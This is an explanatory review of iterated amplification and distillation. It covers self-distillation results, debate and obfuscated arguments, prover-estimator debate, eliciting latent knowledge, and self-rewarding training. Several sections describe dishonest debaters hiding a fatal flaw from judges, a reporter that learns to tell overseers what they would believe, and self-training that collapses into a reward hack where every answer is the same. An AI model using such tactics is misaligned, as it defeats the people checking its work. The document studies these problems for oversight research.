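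Suppose γ is 0.05 and k is 0.2. A model that starts at 30% is guaranteed at least 58% after one round, 69% after two and 71% after three, where the guarantee stops rising. Using four times as many questions would halve k and raise the final guarantee to about 84%, but adding more questions can't raise it past 95%. A model that starts below about 5% gets no benefit, because it has too few correct answers to learn from.

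The formula limits what the theory can guarantee rather than what training can achieve, but experiments by Liu and colleagues show a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and the other set contains easy exercises in algebra, arithmetic and similar topics.

| Model | Problems | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
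| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 27.5 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | DeepMind Mathematics | 37.0 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepMind Mathematics | 85.1 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | DeepMind Mathematics | 97.9 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.7 |

The models gained most when the problems were neither too hard nor too easy for them. The amount of data also mattered. Qwen3-8B reached 32.9% on GSM8K with 2,400 questions a round and up to 16 attempts at each. With 600 questions a round, it ended at 23.5%, lower than where it started.

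One way to keep problems at the right difficulty is to make them harder as the model improves, as Christiano and colleagues did with their puzzles in 2018. Liu and colleagues compared this with using the same mixture of problems in every round. Raising the difficulty put Qwen3-8B up to 17 points ahead on sums with several numbers, but moving strictly from easy to medium to hard left it 6.6 points behind on finding the nearest whole-number root. According to their theory, moderate steps between levels work better, because a model that jumps too far gets few answers right at the next level.

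Average accuracy can rise even as a model loses the ability to solve many problems. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports three rounds of STaR on problems of selected difficulty, during which accuracy rose from 55.0% to 60.6%. By the end, the model could solve 149 new problems but had lost 106 that it could solve at the start. Some of these changes would appear even if an unchanged model were tested twice. Training on majority-vote answers instead brought accuracy to 60.5% in the second round, but it fell to 59.0% in the third, while the number of lost problems kept rising.

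Another loss, in the variety of the model's answers, matters more for amplification. *SPECTRUM* (2026) describes five rounds in which a model trained on its own programs without any filter. Each attempt became more likely to be correct, but the correct programs became less varied. Drawing many samples and picking the best works only if the samples differ, so distillation can improve the model's first answer while leaving the next round of amplification with fewer distinct answers to choose from.

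### When the student becomes the next teacher

In IDA, each new model has to answer questions well and also be a good assistant to H in the next round, and training it for one job can make it worse at the other.

*ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in agents built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The agents did simulated household tasks by reading descriptions and typing commands. In each cycle, an agent attempted a set of tasks and wrote a summary of what it had learned from each complete attempt. A frozen copy of the agent then acted as teacher with the summary in its prompt, and the student learned to match the teacher without seeing the summary. The trained student served as both agent and teacher in the next cycle.

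They ran three cycles with two existing versions of self-distillation, called OEL and SDPO. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the Qwen3-4B agent completed without a summary, on tasks unlike those in training:

| Method | Before | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OEL | 39.6 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 38.5 |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 39.6 | 57.3 | 63.5 | 67.2 |
| SDPO | 39.6 | 44.8 | 50.5 | 44.3 |
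| SDPO with ReSAIL | 39.6 | 56.5 | 61.5 | 64.3 |

OEL lost all its gains. The larger agent did even worse. It rose from 57.0% to 66.7% in the first cycle, then fell to 41.4% by the third.

The likely cause is that ordinary self-distillation trains the student only to act without a summary. The same parameters also determine how well it uses a summary, and nothing in the objective protects that ability. ReSAIL adds such a protection:

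L = L_sel + λL_ret

L_sel is the usual self-distillation loss, computed only on the 5% of steps where the summary changes the teacher's predictions most. L_ret keeps the student's predictions close to the current teacher's when the student is given a summary, and λ is the weight on L_ret.

Jin and colleagues tested this explanation by giving agents the same tasks and summaries after each cycle. Without L_ret, success with a summary fell from 61.5% after the first cycle to 44.8% after the third, whereas with L_ret it rose from 58.9% to 70.3%. Choosing the most informative steps was not enough by itself, as success without a summary fell from 61.5% after one cycle to 37.8% after three. These results are fairly strong evidence that the teacher's decline was a large part of the problem. However, the tests covered only three cycles of small models, and the reported margins of error reflect chance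 in the agents' choice of words rather than differences between training runs.

How often the teacher changes also matters. *Spatial-OPSD* (2026) describes training a four-billion-parameter model to reason about space in images. Replacing the teacher after every training step made training collapse, and never replacing it stopped the gains after the first round. Replacing it once a round let the model keep improving. Sick and colleagues instead used a running average of the student's recent versions as the teacher, much as Christiano and colleagues had done with X. Their model scored 47.7% on MMLU this way, but 38.1% when the teacher was the latest student.

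The run with the averaged teacher is also one of the longest. Accuracy rose from 43.1% after three rounds to 47.7% after seven, then was 46.2% after both twelve and twenty. Accuracy levelled off without collapsing, even though the training had no outside answer key.

### A production recipe next to IDA

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its V4 models, describes a recipe in which on-policy distillation replaces a stage of reinforcement learning that the previous model had used. It has three main steps:

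1. DeepSeek fine-tunes separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding.
2. Each specialist goes through reinforcement learning. It writes several responses to the same prompt, and training favours those that score better than the rest of the group.
3. A single student writes its own responses and learns from the token probabilities of more than ten specialists.

The objective for the third step is

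L = Σᵢ wᵢ D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is the i-th specialist and wᵢ is its weight. DeepSeek uses the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because earlier shortcuts that looked only at the token the student had chosen often made training unstable.

| IDA | DeepSeek's recipe |
|---|---|
| H combines many calls to get a better answer | A specialist makes several attempts, and training favours the higher-scoring ones |
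| H's judgement determines what counts as better | Rules and test cases score the attempts where possible, and otherwise the model grades them against a rubric |
| X learns to give the amplified answer in one call | One student learns from many specialists |
| H uses the new X in the next round | The report describes only one pass |

Distillation in the third row serves a different purpose from distillation in IDA, although the row looks like the closest match. It combines many skills in one model, whereas IDA uses it to make a slow process fast. Each specialist already answers in one call, as the student does. DeepSeek doesn't try to remove slow reasoning altogether, and V4 has three settings for how long to think. Evans and colleagues had proposed a similar mix of fast and slow reasoning for IDA.

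In the second row, a verifiable reward replaces the overseer. A program can check the answer, so nobody has to split the problem or judge the parts. The specialists learn which answers are better before distillation begins. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar recipe with seven specialists, in which the developers switch off the checker's rewards during distillation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with twelve, in which the model is distilled only to match the specialists. The steps aren't always this separate. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training for a model called MiMo-V2-Flash can mix the specialists' scores with rewards for the outcome.

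DeepSeek's recipe would have to rely on the rubric to grade a transit plan. The model that writes the responses also grades them, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both, with a small set of human annotations. This grader is the closest thing in the recipe to H, but it may overlook the same problems when grading as when writing.

Developers have also had to keep models from losing old skills. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that training for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used an earlier version of the student as an extra teacher in areas that no specialist covered, an approach loosely similar to ReSAIL's L_ret. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging just two experts, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The type of task determines which expert teaches, so the safety expert's behaviour won't necessarily carry over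 to agentic work.

### The forecast in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, forecast that IDA would become a major source of progress. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain makes the method work at scale in March 2027. OpenBrain's model thinks for longer, uses tools and consults other copies of itself. An equally intensive process picks out the best results, and reinforcement learning trains the model to reach them faster. Repeating this produces Agent-3, a cheap and superhuman coder.

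In the scenario, early versions of IDA had worked for years on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. In 2027, models become good enough at judging "more subjective things", such as the quality of a piece of work, that the method spreads to many other tasks. OpenBrain still finds it hard to train good judgement about which research to pursue, because feedback is slow and data are scarce.

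Developers had documented several of these techniques by the middle of 2026. On-policy distillation was part of ordinary production training, and DeepSeek was using a model's own judgements as rewards for tasks that are hard to verify. But these training methods don't combine the techniques into the repeating loop that the scenario describes, and the closest public claim to such a loop is still Deep Cogito's.

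Repeated training has also produced smaller gains in published experiments than in the scenario. The gains often shrank or reversed within a few rounds, although the models were far smaller than the leading ones. A company in OpenBrain's position would probably keep a better method secret, so published methods may understate what developers can do.

AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and estimated that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. This estimate doesn't test the scenario's forecast about IDA, which depends mostly on whether models can judge subjective work well enough to train on their own judgments. DeepSeek calls its model's scoring "highly robust", but its description of the method gives no error rate.

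## What replaces winning and losing when a task has no score?

A model that trains on its own judgements needs something to stop it from growing more confident in its mistakes. In Go, the result of each finished game does this. In a comment under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Charlie Steiner pointed out that IDA has nothing equivalent, and Christiano largely agreed.

### The exchange between Steiner and Christiano

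Steiner saw two reasons why tree search works as amplification. The program can evaluate positions further ahead, which gives it a better and better estimate of how it is doing. And eventually someone wins, which keeps p, the network's move policy, "from departing reality entirely".

A model can learn to predict a person who consults that same model. Suppose it predicts that the person will say yes. The person reads the prediction, trusts it and says yes, so the prediction comes true. A prediction of no would also have come true. Steiner warned that nothing guarantees that such self-confirming answers exist or that they are good.

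Christiano agreed that there is a real sense in which AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general.

Steiner later admitted misunderstanding the scheme. The tree in IDA is a tree of subquestions, and splitting a question into smaller ones isn't simply circular. Another commenter suggested that the model is grounded anyway, because the person at the bottom has no model to consult. Steiner accepted this for collecting training data, but still saw a difference during amplification, because a simulated game of Go always produces a winner, while a simulated consultation produces only an answer.

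Christiano left out the score on purpose because, he wrote, nobody knows where to get a reward function that accurately reflects what we care about. He liked that AlphaGo Zero takes a procedure for improving a policy and moves towards a fixed point, a policy that the procedure no longer changes. He thought that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, so a bad score could be worse than none, but that letting a well-meaning policy think for longer might preserve it.

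### An objective implicit in the splitting

Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the objective in IDA is "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies of X". In expert iteration, the search works towards an external goal such as winning, whereas in IDA a good answer is whatever H arrives at by splitting the question and combining the answers to its parts. They added that if there were an external measure of quality, nobody would need a person to propose a way of splitting the question, because an AI could search for whatever predictor worked best.

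Their outline for comparing two transit systems includes the subquestion of how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones. Copies of X can look up interest rates and estimate what the money would earn elsewhere, but the outline also includes a question of values, which is how much the city cares about the future for its own sake.

Suppose one design costs $1 billion to build, and the other costs $700 million plus an extra $30 million a year in maintenance for 20 years. If H discounts future costs by 2% a year, the second design costs about $1.19 billion in today's money, so the first is cheaper. If H discounts them by 10%, the second costs about $955 million and is cheaper. X will learn whichever rate H uses, and no fact about transit can show that H's rate is wrong.

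The result of a Go game, however, both defines the program's goal and exposes errors in its judgement. H's way of splitting questions can define a goal, but it's much less clear that it can expose errors. If H never asks about flooding, X learns a standard for transit plans that ignores flooding, and nothing in training reveals the omission. The 2018 puzzles avoided part of this problem because H could look up true facts about them.

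### What repeated voting does

A small calculation shows why the second job matters. Suppose that every question of a certain kind has two possible answers, and that a model gives the right one with probability p. For amplification, the model answers three times and the majority wins. For distillation, a new model learns to be right exactly as often as the vote. All three samples are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). If the samples are independent, the new model's accuracy is

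p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

The table follows two models through this loop. The last column gives the chance that two samples from the same model agree.

| Round | Model that starts at 60% | Model that starts at 40% | Agreement, for either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.995 |

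The loop strengthens the model's initial tendency to be right or wrong. If p is the model's current accuracy, each round changes it by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Always right and always wrong are therefore both stable fixed points. Without an answer key, a developer would see a model that starts above one half and a model that starts equally far below it become more consistent at the same rate.

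Average accuracy can hide the problem. For example, if a model starts at 70% accuracy on seven tenths of its questions and 40% on the rest, its average rises from 61% to 73% in three rounds, then falls to 70% as the model becomes certain of its wrong answers. The majority-vote training described in *Phantom Gains* also improved average accuracy before losing some of the gain, though that could have other causes.

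A little outside correction goes a long way. If a fraction a of the training answers come from a reliable outside source, the new accuracy is

(1 − a)(3p² − 2p³) + a

When a is one tenth, the model improves to full accuracy if it starts above one third, rather than one half. When a is more than one ninth, it does so from any start. Both results assume that the outside answers are a fair sample of the questions the model faces. Correct answers about construction costs, for example, won't fix its judgement of how much disruption a city should accept.

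### Long chains of decisions

Length is also a problem for IDA. A tree six levels deep, with two subquestions per question, contains 63 people. If each gets one decision right 99% of the time, all 63 are right only about 53% of the time, as in a chain of 63 lookups with the same error rate.

Voting helps most when the copies make their mistakes independently. In that case, a majority vote among three copies at each decision cuts the error rate per decision from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance that all 63 decisions are right rises from 53% to about 98%. If half of the mistakes are ones that all three copies make together, the chance rises to only about 73%, and if all of them are, it stays at 53%. Copies of one model have the same parameters and training, so they probably share many of their errors.

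Christiano described this problem in 2016 and called the remedy reliability amplification. In his version, three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote for the proposals they approve of. He hoped that two good copies could outvote a bad one. If each copy has a small chance ε of being bad, the chance that two or more are bad is about 3ε².

Voting among copies can lower the error rate only if the copies recognise good proposals at better than chance. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. Copies that pick good answers will nearly always disagree with each other, so disagreement doesn't show which answer is bad. If they have no other way to tell, voting cannot bring the error rate below 1%. Open-ended tasks are often like this. Three transit planners may each have a workable plan in mind, and a vote on the first step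 commits all of them to one planner's idea. To keep checking the later steps, they need to agree on a written plan that any of them could continue.

Training on rewards offers some protection against scattered failures by the overseer. If an overseer fails 1% of the time, the average reward for an action changes by only about 0.01, and a very bad action still scores badly. But an overseer who always misjudges the same kind of plan will reward the same bad plans every time.

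### Flaws that nobody can find

All of this voting assumes that someone who examines a faulty step has a fair chance of noticing the fault. Research on debate gives the strongest reason to doubt that assumption.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models debate a question. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most true, useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each debate ends with a winner and a loser, much as a game of Go does. In a recursive debate, the debaters focus on a disputed claim, then on a disputed part of that claim, and so on until the point is small enough for the judge to settle.

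*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) illustrates the appeal of debate with Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. A few key phrases in those laws gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't notice. To catch such phrases without help, they would have needed expert lawyers to check every line, whereas an opponent as skilled as Moses could have pointed them out.

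But the opponent has to be able to find the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

Their simplest example is a number called RSA-2048, which is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows it has factors, but neither can find them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues as follows:

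1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that step 1 or step 2 is false, but identifying the false step each time the ranges get smaller would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to defeat debate, because a judge might see that a search for factors is an odd way to argue. They worried more about the physics arguments, where they could find no feature that distinguished the dishonest ones from the honest ones.

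They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, then argues that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. The first half of the argument is wrong if A is false, and the second half is wrong if A is true, because F is false. Anyone who is unsure about A can't tell which half is wrong. The debater can defend each half in the same way, using a new statement.

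After six rounds of splitting, this argument has 64 steps, and one of them is false. Each step has a 1.6% chance of being false, so an opponent who checks ten steps at random will find the false one only 16% of the time. A vote on each step wouldn't help, because every copy would correctly say that the step is probably true.

An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one. A true explanation of a physics problem may also need dozens of steps, and an error in any of them could ruin it. The dishonest debater can say that there is probably a mistake somewhere without knowing where, and an honest opponent would say the same about an obfuscated argument. For the honest side to win on a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

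They concluded that we can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough to check for a single flaw, or robust enough to hold despite several. They thought many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. An expert may be rightly 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify.

A reply under *Debate update* describes the equivalent problem for IDA, where a question may be split in a way that includes subquestions the model doesn't know how to answer. Someone looking at part of the tree can't always tell whether the tree is good and its answer right, or obfuscated and its answer wrong. The only sure way to find out is to unpack the whole tree, which IDA exists to avoid. If X learns purely by imitation, nobody in the tree is trying to deceive anyone, so obfuscated trees should arise only by accident.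 If X is trained for H's approval, it could learn to produce them because they win that approval.

### Making the liar find the mistake

One remedy is to have the debater write out the whole argument before the opponent points to a flaw. The opponent can then look for a contradiction in a fixed text, and the judge reads only one step. This works for arguments short enough to write down. But if a model reaches its answer in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, the full text has a million steps. Expanding only the disputed step would reduce this to 2,000, but that kind of shortcut makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

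*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the opponent set test questions of the same kind as the subquestions. In the RSA case, the opponent could multiply two primes and ask the debater whether the product has a factor below some number. The opponent knows the answer, and a debater who can't find it has no good reason to be sure about RSA-2048. This approach works only for some kinds of problem, because it isn't always possible to make up a similar question with a known answer.

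Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed who has to find the flaw. Their debate has a prover, who argues for an answer, and an estimator, who only gives probabilities. It goes like this:

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
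3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. If the prover said "too high" or "too low", it gains points when the new probabilities bear this out and loses points when they point the other way.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. At the bottom, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 0.4. A prover that said "too high" gains 0.5 times the stake for that round, and one that said "too low" loses the same amount. The estimator's score is the opposite of the prover's, apart from a small opening reward that depends on whether the prover's answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate.

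Suppose the prover gives an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore can't profit from a mistake in the estimator's probabilities unless it can locate that mistake.

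Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average gain close to zero, using not much more computation than the prover. An honest prover is guaranteed a positive payoff if it can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable. The stakes grow at each level, so the honest prover wins back more than it has lost when a lying estimator finally has to tell the truth or a human gives the verdict.

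An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subanswer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Flaws would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to erase the majority. If each supporting study has a 25% chance of being overturned, flaws could overturn exactly a quarter of them every time, and the conclusion would be certain to fail. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%.

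A case for a transit line that draws on a hundred separate estimates of demand may therefore do well in this debate, but one that depends on every step of a long argument being right will probably lose, even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both.

The protocol is a closer substitute for a game's winner than a simple vote is. If the prover's average payoff stays above a known threshold, training has succeeded and the prover's answers are nearly always right. Developers can therefore check training without an answer key, as long as the human verdicts that settle the debate are right. If people consistently misjudge some type of claim, a prover can steer the debate towards claims of that type.

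The guarantee also requires a large computation by the estimator. Its size includes a factor of q × 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. Splitting each claim into fewer subclaims makes the tree deeper, and the honest prover's guaranteed payoff shrinks by a factor of ρ at every level. The main theorem in an earlier version had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the researchers have since found and fixed.

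Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it solved the original examples. A judge could always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones. The new protocol does this only when a stable argument exists, and nobody knows yet how many real questions have one.

### Knowledge that no question brings out

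Arguments can be obfuscated, and a model may also know things for which it has no argument that a person could follow. Christiano called such knowledge "inaccessible information" in 2020.

A model that has learned to predict what a certain person will say next may have built up a detailed representation of what the person is thinking, because that makes its predictions better. Trainers can compare a predicted sentence with the real one, but if the model reports what the person is thinking, they have nothing to compare the report with. Similarly, it's easier to check a prediction of what a bank statement will show than a claim about who really controls the money.

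Christiano counted information as accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gives the checkable answers would also give that information. A model that predicts the next day well might also predict the next year, although he thought such transfer was "kind of dicey". A model of a person is a harder case because predicting speech doesn't require any machinery for putting the person's thoughts into words. There is therefore no reason for that machinery to appear by itself.

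Splitting questions doesn't reliably bring such knowledge out. An engineer may feel, from thousands of past cases, that some code will be hard to maintain, but be able to offer little support for this intuition except that it has usually been right. A model's prediction that a transit line will disappoint might have a similar basis. H can ask the model for reasons, but each reason may be much weaker evidence than the overall impression. This doesn't matter in Go, because training strengthens any judgment that helps the network win, such as that a group of stones is weak, whether or not anyone can explain it.

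Losing this knowledge could be harmful. Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured numbers. It would erode everything it couldn't measure, including customers' goodwill, its ability to hire and the quality of its code. He feared that people who rely only on accessible information would lose out in the same way to AI systems that use all the information they have.

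The obvious solution is to train the model to answer such questions anyway, which led to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the sequence with the highest rating. In one sequence, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The video looks perfect, but to predict it correctly, the model must in some sense know about the picture.

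Suppose the developers train a second part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They use only simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The direct translator reports what the model knows about the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

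They give the same answers in every training case and differ only when the video would fool a person. If the people who label the examples make mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator, because the simulator copies those mistakes.

Amplification could help people understand more, so that fewer videos fool them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume for the sake of argument that this works as well as anyone could hope, with AI assistants explaining everything they can, but they still find a case where it fails. Training a network on data may take far less compute to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process of explanation that people can follow. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train than one that only predicts the shape. With the same amount of compute, the predictor could then contain knowledge that the whole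 tree of people and assistants lacks.

This is a serious limit on IDA, but it may not be fatal. Christiano said that the difficulty isn't specific to amplification and that he knew of no approach that made real progress on it. In 2020 he still considered iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up, though he doubted that it could be enough on its own. *Eliciting latent knowledge* also deliberately considers the worst case, so one plausible failure is enough to rule out a method. A real model might well learn to translate directly, which the paper finds plausible at first sight, but it gives no argument that a model must do so.

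For a transit plan, inaccessible information mostly means that the plan is worse than it could have been. The danger is greater when a model chooses plans by how good they will look, as in the vault example, because it may use that information to make a plan appear successful.

### Four possible anchors

Anything that takes over the winner's second job has to be able to show that the model's judgement is wrong. There are four main candidates:

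1. Facts at the bottom of the tree. Copies of X can look up what a similar tunnel cost or how many people ride an existing line. Such facts can expose a false premise, but not a bad rule for combining premises or a question that nobody asked.
2. Human judgement at each step. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, hopes that every answer we rely on can be traced back to a context in which a person "fully understood why that answer is correct". This is the only anchor of the four that can settle questions of value. It fails when each step looks fine and the whole is wrong, or when people share a bias.
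3. Delayed outcomes. A transit line eventually opens, and passengers use it or they don't. This is the closest thing to a finished game, because it counts against a bad forecast whatever reasoning produced it, including an intuition that the model can't explain. Results over ten years come too late and too rarely to train on, so developers would have to use short forecasts and hope that the skill carries over to long ones.
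4. Checkable tasks. A model can practise on mathematics, code and other questions with known answers, where errors do come to light, and then apply the same habits of judgement to transit plans. The training signal is plentiful and hard to fool. But the vault's reporter also trained on questions with known answers, and a model that had learned only to say what its examiners believe would pass them all.

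## Can a model judge its own work?

Facts, human judgments, outcomes and answer keys come from outside the model, and they are slow or expensive to collect for open-ended tasks. The cheapest alternative is to let the model grade its own answers.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters write several answers to each prompt and mark them itself. The model was then trained to favour its highest-marked answer over its lowest, and the resulting model wrote and marked the next batch. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another language model chooses between two answers, two rounds raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers also grew to more than twice their original length. Language models tend to favour longer answers when judging, so part of the gain may have come from the extra length.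 Chu, Jeon and colleagues warn in *J-Zero* (2026) that a model trained on its own marks may also reinforce its own biases.

### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own marks only if it can tell its better answers from its worse ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a number. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that model f writes, and let f[g] stand for the answers that remain after model g has judged them and thrown out those it rates badly. The generation-verification gap is

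gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

In self-training, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model gets a certain question right with probability p. When it checks its answers, it accepts a share r of the right ones and a share w of the wrong ones. The gap is then

p(1 − p)(r − w) / (pr + (1 − p)w)

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and when it judges them it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 15 percentage points. If it accepted 80% of right and wrong answers alike, the gain would be zero. If it accepted 60% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, the share of right answers would fall by about 7 points, and training on the accepted answers would make the model worse. The gain is also zero when the model's answers are all right or all wrong, because selecting among them can't change the share that are right.

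After the selection, the model trains on the accepted answers. If this training loses at most ε in quality, then

next quality ≥ current quality + gap − ε

Without a gap, the accepted answers are on average no better than the model's usual answers, and they provide no information about which answers are good.

### Where models have a gap

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of pretrained-only models. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged them, for example by reasoning about an answer and scoring it from 1 to 10.

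On mathematics problems, the smallest models got some answers right, but their gap was zero or less with nearly every way of judging. Larger models could usually improve on their own answers. With the more reliable ways of judging, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. Combining ways of judging also helped. For Qwen-2 72B, three of them had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points each, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to about 3.7 points.

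On trivia questions, by contrast, the gap stayed below one point at every model size, even for a model that answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that never learned who won a certain match can't recognise a correct guess.

The most surprising result was that the 7B model had no gap on four-by-four sudoku puzzles, even though checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one. Qwen-2 72B did have a large gap. It solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and selecting among its own answers added 17 points. Christiano argued for rewards on the grounds that judging is usually easier than producing. That may be true of a task but not of a particular model, because the model may not be capable of judging.

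The gap also shrinks as the cycle is repeated. Song and colleagues tested this with four Qwen-1.5 models on school mathematics, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of the model's size. The models also became less likely to get a question right at least once in many attempts, probably because they had settled on wrong answers to some questions and stopped producing the rare right ones.

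In the first round, two of the models improved by more than their gap. They had learned to put the answer in the format the test required, which raised their scores without making them better at mathematics.

### Rewarding agreement

A model can also grade itself without judging whether each answer is right. It answers a question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. At each training step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model using the correct answers, then tested both versions on competition problems that neither had trained on.

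With two of the three training sets, training on votes worked about as well as training on the answer key. At its best, it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,400 harder problems, the two models improved together at first. Somewhere between 400 and 600 steps, the model trained on votes peaked and then collapsed, while the model trained on the answer key kept improving. Longer training on one of the easier sets also ended in a collapse.

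As accuracy fell, the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This strategy earns the highest possible reward, because 32 identical answers always agree. A developer watching only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

The majority-vote calculation in the previous section treats each question separately, so its worst case is a model that is confident in the wrong answer to that question. The real model did worse than this and ended up giving the same answer to every question.

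Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the right moment. Correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, were enough to find the peak.
- They took the votes once, from the original model, and never updated them. Training became much more stable and the results were about as good.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This prevented the collapse through three passes over the data and gave results close to training with the answer key on the full set. The frequency of the winning answer was a good enough guide to which problems were easy, so this remedy needed no correct answers.

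The second remedy is a problem for the hope that model and judge will improve together. In this experiment, updating the labels as the model improved brought little or no benefit and helped cause the collapse.

### Gains from random rewards

Even a gain in accuracy on new problems doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its score on a set of 500 math problems rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

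A random judge has a gap of zero, so the gain can't have come from selection. The training procedure probably strengthened habits that the model already had and that happened to correlate with correct answers, such as setting out its reasoning as if writing a program.

Shafayat and colleagues used the same Qwen model in all their experiments. Their comparison with the answer key doesn't show how much the votes contributed, because both versions could have gained the same improvement regardless of which answers were rewarded. A run with random rewards and a run with another family of models would help separate that improvement from the effect of the votes. Anyone who reports that a model has improved by judging itself should include both runs.

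### When the model also writes the questions

R-Zero (2025), by Huang and colleagues, also removed the need for outside questions. It makes two copies of one model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger writes mathematics problems that are hard for the Solver, and the Solver trains on them, using its own most common answer to each as the label. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls R-Zero the first "ungrounded" approach of this kind and describes a variant that mixes in examples from people.

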